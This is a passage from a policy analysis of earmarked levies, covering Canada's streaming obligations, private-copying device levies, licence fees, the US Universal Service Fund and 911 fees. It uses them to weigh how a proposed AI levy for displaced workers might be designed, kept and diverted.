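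Independent producers did not do especially well. The CRTC abolished a rule that had reserved for them 75% of what the largest Canadian broadcasters were required to spend on drama, documentaries and similar programmes. The Directors Guild of Canada had predicted that ending the old requirements would cost C$200 million. If any group captured the May decision, it was the big domestic broadcasters, who got a lower rate and became eligible to receive their foreign rivals' money as partners.

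The case for the rules is still reasonable. As the CRTC pointed out, viewers were moving to streaming services. Even after the cut, Canadian broadcasters would have had to spend a larger share of their revenue than Netflix. Producers wanted to own the copyright because the owner earns money each time a programme sells abroad or to another service. A Canadian company that makes a series for a fee and leaves the rights to the streaming service cannot make those later sales.

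Unifor (2026), Canada's largest private-sector union, which represents many media workers, urged the government to go ahead with the contributions immediately. Dozens of cultural organisations also asked Carney to keep them (The Canadian Press, *Cultural sector urges Carney not to scrap streamers’ CanCon financial contributions*, 2026). Many of these groups would have received the money or worked for companies that would have.

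Geist objected that foreign companies would be paying for their competitors' cut. He also points out that streaming services already promote Canadian programmes around the world and that the CRTC gave them no credit for it. Large Canadian groups got no credit for international promotion either, but medium-sized Canadian broadcasters could count it for up to 10% of their required spending. The CRTC feared that large companies would spend less on making programmes if they could count it.

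The government's intervention in June protected the recipients as well as the streaming services. An official said that C$200 million of the promised C$600 million a year would go to the funds named in the 2024 order, according to the radio station CJME. Another C$220 million would go to a fund that the CRTC (2026) had announced 13 days earlier for channels of special importance, such as the parliamentary channel CPAC. The official said the idea was to replace the money that the streaming services would no longer pay. Netflix called the decision a great step in the right direction, but the chair of the producers' association feared that Ottawa had "sold out Canadian culture".

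### How much of the spending is new

Additionality is the part of levy-funded spending that would not have happened without the levy. If a government requires a streaming service to spend $100 million on local programmes, and the service would have spent $80 million anyway, the rule adds $20 million. The government can still announce $100 million, so compliance figures are a poor measure of the rule's effect.

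Rules about which spending counts make this harder to work out. Suppose only $30 million of the original $80 million qualifies, because the service keeps the copyright in everything else. It could move the other $50 million into productions that qualify and add $20 million. Local producers who keep their copyright would then get $70 million more work, but total spending would rise by only $20 million. If the service instead kept funding all its own productions, total spending would rise by $70 million. Geist expects some streaming services to reallocate existing spending to meet the rules on paper.

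The extra money may also push up production costs. If film crews and studios are already busy and their prices rise by 10%, $100 million buys what about $91 million bought before. The extra $20 million in that total therefore adds only about $11 million of production at the old prices. Local broadcasters also have to pay the higher prices, though they receive none of the extra money.

A further loss occurs when new payers replace old ones. The CRTC said its rules would ensure stable contributions of more than C$2 billion a year, a minimum that it expected companies to exceed. But if a streaming service spends C$50 million more because of the rules and a Canadian broadcaster spends C$50 million less, Canadian producers as a whole gain nothing. The rules might still have prevented a decline, since the broadcasters were asking for relief in any case.

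The association representing streaming companies in Canada says that global studios and streaming services already commit C$1 billion a year to financing Canadian content, on top of what they spend making films and series there, The Canadian Press reported. The association is an interested party, but a proper estimate of how much a levy adds to what companies would have spent anyway would have to start from a similar figure.

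Kostovska and colleagues called in 2022 for an evaluation of Europe's investment obligations, but no published study appears to separate the investment that the rules added from what the services would have spent anyway, or to measure how far the rules raised production costs. A convincing study would need each service's spending in countries with and without an obligation, before and after it began, along with what crews and studios charged. The services hold most of that information and have little reason to publish it.

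The evidence on levies that pay into funds is not much better. Alaoui and colleagues studied device levy payments to about 1,600 French music and film producers and concluded that it was impossible to tell whether the money had led to any extra projects. The payments were 1% to 4% of the producers' value added, so most of these companies would presumably have made much the same things without them.

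Canada did review the results of one narrower measure. Since 2017 several broadcasters had received extra credit for programmes by producers from minority-language communities, so that C$100 spent on them counted as C$125. Over five years the share of spending on French-language programmes of this kind rose from 2.8% to 3.6%, but for English-language ones it fell from 0.4% to 0.1%. The regulator, the CRTC, decided that the credit had not worked and proposed a guideline of 2% instead. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the credit.

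### Licence fees and their main beneficiary

A broadcast licence fee avoids most arguments about distribution because nearly all the money goes to broadcasters already chosen by law. In Germany, they received 98% of the revenue in 2025.

Supporters argue that this arrangement protects journalists, because a broadcaster with its own income doesn't need to please advertisers or ask ministers for money every year while its reporters are investigating them. Germany adds further protection by having KEF, a body of 16 independent experts, one from each federal state, estimate the broadcasters' needs.

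In practice the protection is incomplete, because the German states have left the rate below KEF's recommendations. In the UK the government sets the fee, so the BBC has to negotiate with the people it reports on, though less often than it would under an annual budget.

The opposing argument is that the fee entrenches the BBC. A new company with a better idea for a programme cannot bid for the money, and commercial broadcasters face a rival that households have to fund. People who watch any other channel live must also pay for the BBC, even if they hardly watch it. Between 2019 and 2022 the UK tried a partial alternative, a fund that producers could apply to for children's programmes on commercial channels. The money was left over from an earlier licence fee settlement, and the government did not continue the scheme.

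The independence argument seems strongest for news, since governments have an obvious interest in controlling it. It is much weaker for quiz shows, which other companies also make. A fund for displaced workers would not need editorial independence, but it would need protection from ministers who wanted to spend the money on something else. The incumbency argument applies fully to such a fund. If the law gave all the money to an existing retraining agency, there would be no chance to test other ways of helping people.

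### Exemptions and revenue thresholds

Exempting small payers can help new companies or hold them back, depending on how the exemption works. Canada's obligation would have applied to all of a service's annual revenue once that revenue reached C$25 million. A streaming service with C$24.9 million would have owed nothing, and one with C$25 million would have had to spend C$3.75 million. Such an exemption shelters small services but gives growing ones a good reason to stay small, while established services are already far above the threshold.

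The usual remedy is to charge only the revenue above the threshold, as France does with its music streaming levy. At the same 15% rate, a service with C$30 million in revenue would owe C$750,000 instead of C$4.5 million. But the largest companies also get the exemption on their first C$25 million, so the levy raises a little less or needs a slightly higher rate.

Canada also counted revenue across a corporate group, which prevents a company from avoiding the levy by splitting into units that each fall below the threshold. The streaming companies' association objected that niche services earning very little would have to pay because a large company owns them. It preferred a threshold of C$50 million per service. Quebec's producers' association wanted C$10 million, which would have brought in more payers and more money for its members.

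Exemptions that require paperwork tend to favour large organisations. In France, businesses that buy phones for work can sign an exemption agreement with Copie France, which collects the levy, or ask it for a refund. Copie France therefore decides who is exempt, using criteria it has not formally set out, although it rejected only 19% of exemption applications between 2012 and 2021.

Few businesses apply for exemptions or refunds. Alaoui and colleagues estimate that these covered about 7% of the phones and 11% of the tablets sold to businesses in 2021. Fewer than 1,000 of the country's roughly four million companies had exemption agreements. The public sector accounted for 80% of the money involved and small and medium-sized companies for 11%. Refunds for professional use came to 0.7% of what Copie France collected in 2020, compared with 4% in Italy and 2.8% in Belgium.

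Exempting business purchases automatically would cost rightsholders an estimated €45 million a year on phones and tablets, about 15% of the levy's total income. They therefore benefit when hardly any businesses claim the exemption they are legally entitled to. The complicated claim forms may not be deliberate, but rightsholders have no reason to simplify them. An AI levy that exempted hospitals or schools only after they applied for a refund could have the same problem.

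### The board of an AI fund

An AI fund for displaced workers would face the same choices, along with the problem of who would represent the workers. Displaced workers have no organisation of their own, so unions, employers and training companies would probably speak for them. Unions mostly represent people who still have jobs, and training companies would be selling courses to the fund. If training companies held a third of the board's seats, the board would be unlikely to conclude that laid-off clerks mainly needed cash.

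AI companies would presumably want seats too, as French manufacturers have, but they don't all want the same levy. A company with an expensive model might support a fixed charge per token, because the charge would be a larger share of cheaper competitors' prices. It might also favour detailed reporting rules that its own lawyers could handle easily. A start-up that runs downloadable models for its customers could, like the French phone refurbishers, get a chance to speak but no vote.

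One way to limit this is to separate the people who set the rate from those who spend the money, as Germany does. An expert body could recommend a rate based on job-loss figures that a national statistics office collected and published, and a separate agency could pay the workers. Politicians could still ignore the recommendation, but they would have to do so in public. The evidence would be harder to gather than evidence of private copying, because people know roughly which songs they copied, but a company may not know how many of its redundancies AI caused. If the fund paid the company's former staff, the company would also have a reason to blame AI for every redundancy.

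The statute could fix the share of the money that goes directly to workers, much as French law fixes the performers' share. One agency could make the payments, which would avoid a chain of intermediaries each taking a fee. The rules should also cover unclaimed money. If it went into the board's grant budget, the board would gain whenever it failed to find someone entitled to a payment, so adding it to the next year's payments would be safer.

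Canada's rules would be a useful model if AI companies were allowed to fund training themselves. The CRTC agreed to count spending on training only if it went to a third party, clearly benefited the broadcasting system and produced measurable results. Courses on using a company's own chatbot would probably not qualify under similar rules.

Additionality matters for direct payments as well. Suppose an insurance company would have given each clerk it laid off €10,000, and a new fund also pays each of them €10,000. If the company responds by cutting its own payment to a legal minimum of €4,000, the clerk receives €14,000 instead of €20,000, and €6,000 of the levy has in effect gone to the insurance company. The fund could require employers to maintain their previous severance pay, but that gives no baseline for a company that has never laid anyone off.

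## Whether levy income lasts and keeps its purpose

A finance ministry can let a new levy replace money it was already spending, much as an insurance company can cut its severance pay once a public fund exists. It can also spend the proceeds on something else. A levy can also raise less each year as people stop buying the product it applies to, which has happened to several of the oldest earmarked levies.

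### Device levies from tapes to streaming

The first private-copying levies were on tape recorders. Countries later added blank cassettes, recordable CDs, music players and eventually phones, tablets and computers. Each addition usually needed a new tariff or a change in the law, and manufacturers often fought it in court.

Levy income has lasted in countries that kept their lists of levied devices up to date. The worldwide total that CISAC reports has stayed near its 2007–2010 level in real terms, except in 2016, when settlements pushed it up. Income from phones and computers roughly replaced income from blank CDs and DVDs, which have nearly vanished from shops. Still, a flat total is a weak result for a period in which almost everyone in rich countries bought a smartphone.

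Other countries did not update their lists. Japan's levy doesn't cover phones, tablets or computers, and its revenue has fallen sharply. CISAC estimates that adding them could raise up to €212.7 million. Canada still applies its levy only to blank audio media, because a court ruled in 2004 that it could not extend to devices with built-in memory. The American levy, which dates from 1992, applies only to certain audio recording technologies. People in all three countries kept copying music, but on equipment the levies did not cover.

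A government can also cut a levy whose base is still healthy. In 2024 Paraguay changed how it calculated the levy on imported devices, which halved the revenue from them, and rightsholders needed a second decree in 2025 to get it back.

Streaming threatens phone levies in a different way, by weakening the reason for them. Someone who listens to music on Spotify still buys a phone, on which the levy is charged, but makes fewer of the private copies that the levy is supposed to compensate for. Many services let subscribers save songs to play offline. When CISAC wrote its study, the EU's Court of Justice was considering whether those files count as private copies. If they don't, phone levies will be harder to justify even if people keep buying phones. An AI levy justified as compensation for lost jobs would have the same weakness. After a few years of low unemployment, AI companies could call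 for its repeal, however much AI they were selling.

### The Universal Service Fund

Representative Greg Casar has suggested a different model for an AI levy, the US Universal Service Fund. The fund's charge changes every quarter so that it always raises what the fund needs (Casar, 2026, *Tax AI to Create Jobs*). This has kept the money coming, but the rate has risen about eightfold since 2000.

The fund spends about $8 billion a year on phone and internet service for people whom the market would serve badly. It takes $9.25 a month off the phone bills of low-income households, subsidises networks in rural areas, and pays part of the communications costs of schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress created the current system in 1996 and required every company that carries calls between states to contribute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator,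 sets the rate, which it calls the contribution factor:

contribution factor = projected cost of the programmes for the quarter ÷ projected revenue from interstate and international telecommunications

The formula uses the revenue that companies expect to collect from their final customers. Each company pays its own share of that revenue multiplied by the factor. It can recover the money through a line on its customers' bills, at a rate no higher than the factor, according to the law firm TLP's notice *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026). A customer with $10 of interstate charges paid up to $3.88 in the third quarter of 2026.

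The surcharge is also revenue for the phone company, so the FCC reduces the company's reported revenue by a second percentage, the circularity factor, to avoid charging the levy on the levy. *Contribution Factors*, from the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit that runs the fund for the FCC, lists this factor as 27.8% for that quarter. A company that bills $100 for calls and adds $38.80 reports $138.80. Taking off 27.8% leaves about $100, and 38.8% of that is almost exactly the surcharge it collected.

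The cost of the programmes has been fairly stable, but the revenue on which the levy is charged has not. The table's figures come from the FCC's *Universal Service Monitoring Report* (2025), except for the first column, which is the FCC's contribution base minus the surcharges, and the last, which is the average of the four quarterly contribution factors.

| Year | Revenue that the levy charges | Surcharges on bills | Companies' other revenue | Average contribution factor |
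|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $48.3 billion | $9.1 billion | $311 billion | 17.9% |
| 2020 | $33.4 billion | $8.1 billion | $380 billion | 23.6% |
| 2024 | $24.0 billion | $8.9 billion | $469 billion | 34.4% |

From 2016 to 2024, the revenue subject to the levy halved and the factor nearly doubled, so the total customers paid in surcharges hardly changed. If the revenue subject to the levy had stayed at its 2016 level, a factor of about 17% would have paid for the 2024 programmes.

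The phone companies' other revenue, which includes broadband, television and equipment, grew by half, and the levy does not apply to it. The FCC's figures also suggest that companies reclassified some of the lost revenue. Mobile service revenue fell by a quarter, from $52.9 billion in 2018 to $39.6 billion in 2019. Americans did not suddenly stop making calls, so companies had probably begun to attribute more of the price of a phone plan to data. A company that sells calls, texts and data for $50 has some freedom in how it divides the $50, and every dollar it moves out of interstate calls is exempt from the levy.

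The USF contribution factor was below 6% in 2000 and stayed under 20% until late 2018, according to the trade news site Broadband Breakfast. It reached 38.8% in the third quarter of 2026 and 42.0% in the fourth (USAC, 2026). It will be 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027, the third record in a row (Neenan, 2026).

Shrinking revenue can't explain all of the latest jump, because the base would have had to fall by a fifth in six months. Quarterly cost projections and corrections also move the factor, which rose from 23.8% to 33.0% between two consecutive quarters of 2022 and then fell to 28.9% in the next. Phone customers may barely notice such swings on a small charge, but companies with annual contracts would find it difficult to price an AI levy that varied this much.

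A high factor also gives customers and companies more reason to avoid the charge, which shrinks the base further. In an invented example, a fund needs $8 billion a year. The base would be $32 billion without a levy, and each percentage point on the rate drives away 1% of that. At 50%, the base is $16 billion and the levy raises exactly $8 billion, the most it can raise at any rate. If the base without a levy then falls to $30 billion, the maximum is $7.5 billion, and no rate raises enough. Nobody has shown that the real fund is near this point, but raising the rate until it brings in enough money works only while customers respond weakly to the increases.

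### Legal challenges to the fund

Opponents have challenged the fund in court for years, partly because the FCC rather than Congress sets the rate. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the contributions are taxes, so Congress had to set a rate or a cap. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's opinion held that the law already limits the amount by requiring the FCC to collect what is "sufficient" for the programmes. That word sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because the law also specifies who may benefit and restricts subsidies to essential, affordable services that most households already have.

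The ruling makes a self-adjusting AI levy easier to defend in the United States, but it relied on how clearly Congress had described the spending. A law would be more vulnerable to challenge if it required an agency to raise whatever was sufficient "to help workers affected by AI" and let the agency decide which workers qualified and what counted as help.

The Court also accepted USAC's role, because the FCC makes the final decisions. USAC belongs to an association of phone companies and supplies the cost and revenue projections behind the factor. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the FCC on a different ground. It held that the FCC had broken a law on government corporations by setting up USAC without specific permission from Congress (Clement, 2026, *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*). The Fifth Circuit cancelled the 38.1%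 factor for the last quarter of 2025 and sent the matter back to the FCC.

Lide and Stokes (2026) note in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* that the ruling directly affects only that one factor, but its reasoning threatens USAC, which has run the fund for almost 30 years. The FCC has kept setting factors since, and consumer groups plan to challenge the decision. Congress could have avoided the problem with a sentence in the 1996 law naming the collecting body, and the drafters of an AI fund can include one in their statute.

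Congress could also widen the base, which would do more for the fund than any court ruling. Lawmakers have discussed this for years. Neenan (2026) reported in *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft* that a bipartisan working group was still preparing a discussion draft in October 2026. A month later, Miller (2026) reported for Fox News in *Americans could face $100 hike in internet bills* that an unfiled draft would charge broadband connections, raise the charge on mobile lines and put no cap on spending. Senator Deb Fischer, one of the negotiators, dismissed the report as gossip.

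Reform of the Universal Service Fund is slow because the people who would pay more can see the new charge coming, even though moving the charge from calls to broadband could leave the total unchanged and lower many phone bills. *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026) reports another idea, which is to make large cloud and data-centre companies contribute. Rural broadband and displaced workers would then compete for money from levies on many of the same companies.

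A levy on AI use, by contrast, would start with a growing base. Casar expects revenue to rise as AI use and layoffs do. The risk would come later, from how the levy defines AI use. Phone calls became one feature of a data plan, and AI bundled with other software could escape a levy in the same way. Casar would measure computing power as well as tokens to stop companies from gaming the count. A levy on all software and cloud revenue would be even harder to escape, but it would also fall on many products that displace no workers.

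### The economics of earmarking

Even a levy with a healthy base may not increase spending on its purpose. James Buchanan's *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963) made the classic case for earmarking. When a single general tax pays for everything, he argued, voters are like shoppers who can buy goods only in a fixed bundle. Someone who wants better roads and a smaller army can only ask for more or less of both. If each service has its own tax, voters can weigh each service against its own tax.

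The argument is strongest when the people who pay also use the service. Drivers who pay a fuel tax for roads can decide whether better roads are worth another cent a litre. AI companies paying to support displaced workers couldn't make that comparison. Households that use AI and fear for their jobs might see a small charge as an insurance premium, which is closer to Buchanan's case.

The main objection to earmarking is that money is interchangeable. Suppose a state wants to spend $100 million on its emergency call centres and a phone fee raises $80 million, so the state adds $20 million from general taxes. If the fee then brings in $90 million, the state can cut its own contribution to $10 million, and the call centres still get $100 million. Every dollar of the fee goes to the call centres, as the law requires, but the extra $10 million in effect goes to the general budget. The earmark forces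 the state to spend more than it wanted to only once the fee raises more than $100 million.

Real governments probably don't adjust this neatly, because ministers and voters pay attention to labels. But the example suggests that earmarking is more likely to add money if the levy is large compared with what the government already spends on the purpose. Most rich countries already spend a great deal on unemployment benefits and some on retraining, so a modest AI levy could replace existing funding for these programs without anyone breaking the law.

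### American emergency-call fees

A real counterpart to the call-centre example is the fee that American states and local governments charge on phone bills to pay for 911, the emergency number. Since 2008, federal law has required the FCC to report each year on which states spend the money on other things, so this spending cannot be excused as unnoticed.

States diverted $285 million of 911 fees in 2017, or 9.7% of the total, according to the FCC's *State Collection and Distribution of 911 and Enhanced 911 Fees and Charges*. New York, Montana and Rhode Island moved money into their general funds. In 2018, five states diverted $197.9 million (FCC, 2019). By 2023, the diverted share had fallen to 5.35% (FCC, 2024).

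Publicity seems to have helped with some states, as Montana, Rhode Island and West Virginia are no longer on the list, but Nevada, New Jersey and New York still are. States diverted $215.7 million in 2023, more than in 2018. The share of fees diverted fell over that period, mainly because total fees grew from a little over $2.6 billion to about $4 billion. New Jersey and New York have appeared in these reports year after year, so their legislatures evidently accept the bad publicity in order to keep the money.

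A 5% diversion rate is a fairly good record for an earmark, since about 95% of the fees went to emergency calls. But the FCC counts fees as diverted only when a state spends them on something else. If a state spends all its fees on 911 while cutting its own contribution, the FCC records no diversion, so the rate is a poor measure of how much the fees added to 911 budgets.

### New obligations for the BBC

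The British government used the licence fee for its own purposes without changing the earmark. In 2010 it froze the fee at £145.50 for six years and required the BBC to take on costs that other public budgets had previously covered. The largest was the World Service, the BBC's international broadcaster, which the Foreign Office had funded and which cost about £245 million a year. The BBC also had to support the Welsh-language channel S4C and contribute to the rollout of rural broadband.

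In 2015 the government went further and decided to phase out its funding of free television licences for everyone aged 75 or over, which it had provided since 2000 and which by then cost more than £600 million a year. It left the BBC to decide who should still get a free licence from 2020. Keeping the old policy would have cost the BBC an estimated £745 million a year by 2021/22, roughly a fifth of its licence income. The BBC restricted free licences to over-75s on Pension Credit, so the cut in public spending left it with less money for programmes and other over-75s without free licences.

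The licence fee still went to the BBC, so it was not diverted in the FCC's sense, but the BBC had to cover more costs. It would be easy to add costs to a fund for displaced workers in the same way, for instance by making it responsible for ordinary unemployment benefits whenever a redundancy notice mentions AI.

### Spain's switch to the state budget and back

At the end of 2011 Spain's new government abolished the levy on copying devices, which was unpopular with consumers and technology companies, and promised to compensate rightsholders from the state budget instead. The levy raised about €115 million in 2011. The government set the new compensation at around €5 million a year, arguing that private copying did much less harm than the old tariffs had implied. It reached that conclusion during a budget crisis, when it had a financial reason to favor a low figure.

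Collecting societies sued, and in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Spain. The court held that a country may pay the compensation out of its budget only if the cost ultimately falls on the people who make private copies. Spain's scheme did not meet that condition because companies also pay general taxes, and they have no right to make such copies. Spain's Supreme Court struck down the scheme a few months later, and the device levy returned in August 2017.

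One government decision cut Spanish rightsholders' levy income by more than 95%, and it took them over five years to get the levy back. They succeeded only because EU law entitles them to fair compensation, a protection displaced workers would lack. Canada has replaced the payments due from streaming services with public money, but has so far budgeted for only one year of it.

### Countries that abolished the licence fee

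Many European countries have replaced the household licence fee in the past 25 years, usually because a flat charge on televisions looked unfair and out of date. Some replaced it with a separate broadcasting tax and others with money from the general budget.

| Country | Change | Replacement | What happened to the broadcaster's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2000 | General taxation | From 2010 the government planned cuts of about €200 million a year |
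| Finland | 2013 | Earmarked tax on income, with a cap | In 2024 political parties agreed on savings of about €66 million by 2027 |
| Sweden | 2019 | Earmarked charge on income, with a cap | Increases of about 2% a year, well below inflation in 2022 and 2023 |
| Denmark | 2019–2022 | General taxation | Parliament agreed to cut the main broadcaster's budget by 20% over five years |
| France | 2022 | Share of value-added tax | Similar income at first, then cuts |
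| Slovakia | 2023 | Fixed share of national income | The next government cut the share from 0.17% to 0.12% |

France is the largest of these. Until 2022 its households paid a broadcasting fee of €138 a year, which, together with the state's payments for exempt households, brought in about €3.7 billion. Parliament abolished the fee that summer to help with the cost of living and gave the broadcasters a share of value-added tax instead. This roughly matched the old income at first, but the government trimmed the broadcasters' funding as it came under pressure to reduce its deficit. France Télévisions, the main public television group, had to plan savings of well over €100 million for 2026.

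The broadcasters' income fell in those years because parliament votes each year on how much value-added tax revenue they receive, not because that revenue collapsed. Slovakia's formula looked even safer because the law itself stated the share of national income, but the next government had a majority and changed the law within months.

These cases do not prove that abolishing the fee caused the cuts. Denmark's parliament ended the fee and cut the broadcaster in the same agreement, so the politicians who wanted a smaller broadcaster would probably have lowered the fee if they had kept it. Countries with a fee have also limited broadcasters' funding. The British government froze the fee again between 2022 and 2024, when prices were rising quickly, and the German states have refused recommended increases.

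The difference seems to be how much a government gains from a cut. If a licence fee falls by £10, households keep the £10 and the finance minister has no more to spend on hospitals. If general taxation funds the broadcaster, every cut frees money for something else. Governments face that temptation every year, and it would be at least as strong with a workers' fund, because unemployment is highest when governments are shortest of money.

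### What has kept funds going

The longest-lasting funds charge something that people cannot easily stop buying or rename. Germany switched to this approach when it moved its broadcasting contribution from receiving devices to dwellings. The Universal Service Fund kept charging interstate calls, so its rate has had to rise to make up for lost revenue. For AI, a percentage of all revenue from AI products would probably last longer than a fixed charge on tokens, if the law sets out how to value AI inside a larger product. Someone also has to be able to update that rule without waiting for parliament, or the levy will end up like Japan's.

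CISAC says the benchmark for a stable system is countries that review their levies every two to four years using survey data. It does not test this claim, but the comparison between Japan and the countries that extended their levies to phones supports it. A review has to cover what the levy applies to as well as the rate. The FCC reviews the Universal Service Fund's rate four times a year, more often than almost any other levy is reviewed, but the fund's base has kept shrinking. For an AI levy, an annual rate with a reserve to cover quarters of low revenue would be easier on both the companies and the fund.

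Independent control protects a fund only if somebody can enforce it. When one German state, Saxony-Anhalt, blocked an increase in the broadcasting contribution, the broadcasters went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which put the increase into effect in 2021. The court could do so because it reads the constitution's protection of broadcasting as a right to adequate funding. The BBC has no comparable right and had to accept what ministers offered in 2010 and 2015. A law creating an AI fund could give individual workers a legal right to a defined payment, which they or their unions could enforce in court. A board with only a general duty to support displaced workers would have a much weaker case.

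None of this stops a government from cutting its other spending on the unemployed. American federal grants to schools often come with a "maintenance of effort" rule, which requires states to keep up their own spending to get the money. An AI fund could have a similar rule that measures the government's own spending per unemployed person, so that ordinary changes in unemployment would not count as a breach. The rule would need an outside enforcer, because a national government that sets conditions for itself can also waive them.

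## The levies proposed for AI services

The most detailed plans for an AI levy come from members of the US Congress, which has passed none of them. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. All the plans would make technology companies pay, but they differ on whether to tax revenue, tokens, profits or data centres, and on whether to spend the money on creating jobs, spend it on higher unemployment benefits or hold it in a reserve.

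### Casar's tax for public jobs

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced his bill in the House with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on 6 August 2026. It went to the committees responsible for education and taxation (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, a company would owe either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what it charges for AI services, whichever is larger. The 3% also covers certain dealings with related companies. Otherwise, a developer could sell access to a sister company for $1 and owe 3 cents. The levy would apply to companies that develop large models, sell access to them or modify them, with exceptions for some research and nonprofit uses.

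In an interview in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he chose the higher of two measures so that companies could not lower their tax by redefining a token. In May he had wanted to count both tokens and computing power. The bill puts both measures in dollars, which removes most of the problem anyway. If a company redefined its tokens so that each covered twice as much text, it would process half as many, but each would be worth about twice as much.

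The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment is no higher than 5% on the U-4 measure, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. Above 5%, both rates rise by a formula. The bill uses total unemployment, so officials would not have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. But a banking crisis that put people out of work would also raise the tax on AI companies.

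All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would award grants to state and local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week), with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Laid-off workers could apply for these jobs but would not receive direct payments from the fund. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to existing federal training programmes.

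### Kelly's three taxes

On 24 September, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill that would tax the largest technology companies. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) lists the tax bases as digital advertising revenue, AI use measured by the data generated, and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it.

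A tax on excess profits would raise nothing from a company that is losing money, while a tax on AI use would collect from it immediately. The advertising tax would raise money from companies such as Google and Meta that already make large profits. It is the hardest of the three to justify as a charge for displacement, because a company that sells advertisements would pay for jobs that another company's AI had eliminated. It also closely resembles the digital services taxes that the US government has opposed in other countries.

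Sen. Mark Kelly's plan has changed since he outlined it in 2025. *Kelly Releases AI for America*, from his Senate office, quotes an earlier list of possible charges that included one on large-scale use of power, water and land. The bill's three taxes do not include that charge.

The fund would start with $30 billion from the federal budget so that it could help people before the taxes had raised much, and would repay the Treasury over time from its later income. Kelly would use the money to raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks, support small businesses and pay for routes into jobs that depend on human judgment or physical presence. A council of AI experts, including some from labour, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. Colleges and training organisations might also seek its grants, so the bill would need strict rules on conflicts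 of interest.

### Suggestions from executives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, with the proceeds "redistributed in some way". Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Amodei called it a reasonable solution even though it went against his economic interest. Casar's tax on revenue would also start at 3%. Anthropic and OpenAI did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes proposed in Congress.

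Amodei later took a broader and less specific position, writing in a June 2026 essay that governments could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) also describes an Anthropic policy framework with responses to unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. The ideas for raising and sharing revenue are for the last of these levels. A tax that began only at that point would have no money saved when the need was greatest.

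In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests that the leading AI companies start collecting a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens. The government would hold the money outside its general budget, under a law reserving it for displaced workers. It would decide later how to spend the money because, he argues, nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs, or when. DuckDuckGo buys AI from other companies, so it would pay the surcharge.

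His plan avoids locking in the wrong kind of help. But it would be easy for a government to spend a large reserve on something else if no one were entitled to the money, because no worker could sue over a missing payment. Some American states diverted emergency-call fees even though their purpose was well known.

### Drafts from Schatz and Wyden

Kumaresan (2026) reports in *AI Tax Coming?* that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was preparing two bills in March 2026. One would put a progressive excise tax on the revenue of AI companies and help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs. The other would automatically start a government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters in a row.

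Schatz's tax would not be deductible. Companies can normally subtract taxes like this from their profits before calculating corporate income tax, so at the 21% federal rate a deductible tax of $100 million costs a profitable company $79 million. Schatz's would cost it the full $100 million. Deductibility makes no difference to a company without taxable profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had none in October, according to Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*.

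Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax data centres instead. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes an August white paper that proposes ending several tax breaks for data centres and taxing their operators' gross receipts (revenue before costs). Wyden wants the revenue to go first to people whom AI has harmed, and he planned to publish a draft bill in the autumn. Like a levy on AI chips, the tax would also apply to computing unrelated to AI and miss AI that runs abroad.

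Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a different approach, a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. The text from his office would give the government 50% of each company. The government's income would then depend on dividends and share prices, not on AI sales in a given year.

| Proposal | Levy base and rate | Legal payer | Use of the money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Higher of 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | AI companies; some firms that run open-weight models | Public-interest jobs, some training | Bill in House committees |
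| Kelly | Digital advertising revenue, AI use and excess profits | Largest technology companies | Unemployment benefits, job grants, small businesses | Senate bill |
| Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | AI companies | Redistribution, with no method specified | Suggestion |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | Customers, through AI companies | Reserve for displaced workers | Suggestion |
| Schatz | AI companies' revenue, at progressive rates | AI companies | Public hiring of displaced workers | Draft reported in March 2026 |
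| Wyden | Data centres' gross receipts | Data-centre operators | Priority to people AI has harmed | White paper |

### Tokens or revenue

Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, proposed a fixed charge of "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data that large AI companies process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). He did not say what fraction. If the unit were a token, a tenth of a cent would add $1,000 to the price of a million tokens, while a ten-thousandth of a cent would add $1. The current price for many models is $10 or less per million tokens.

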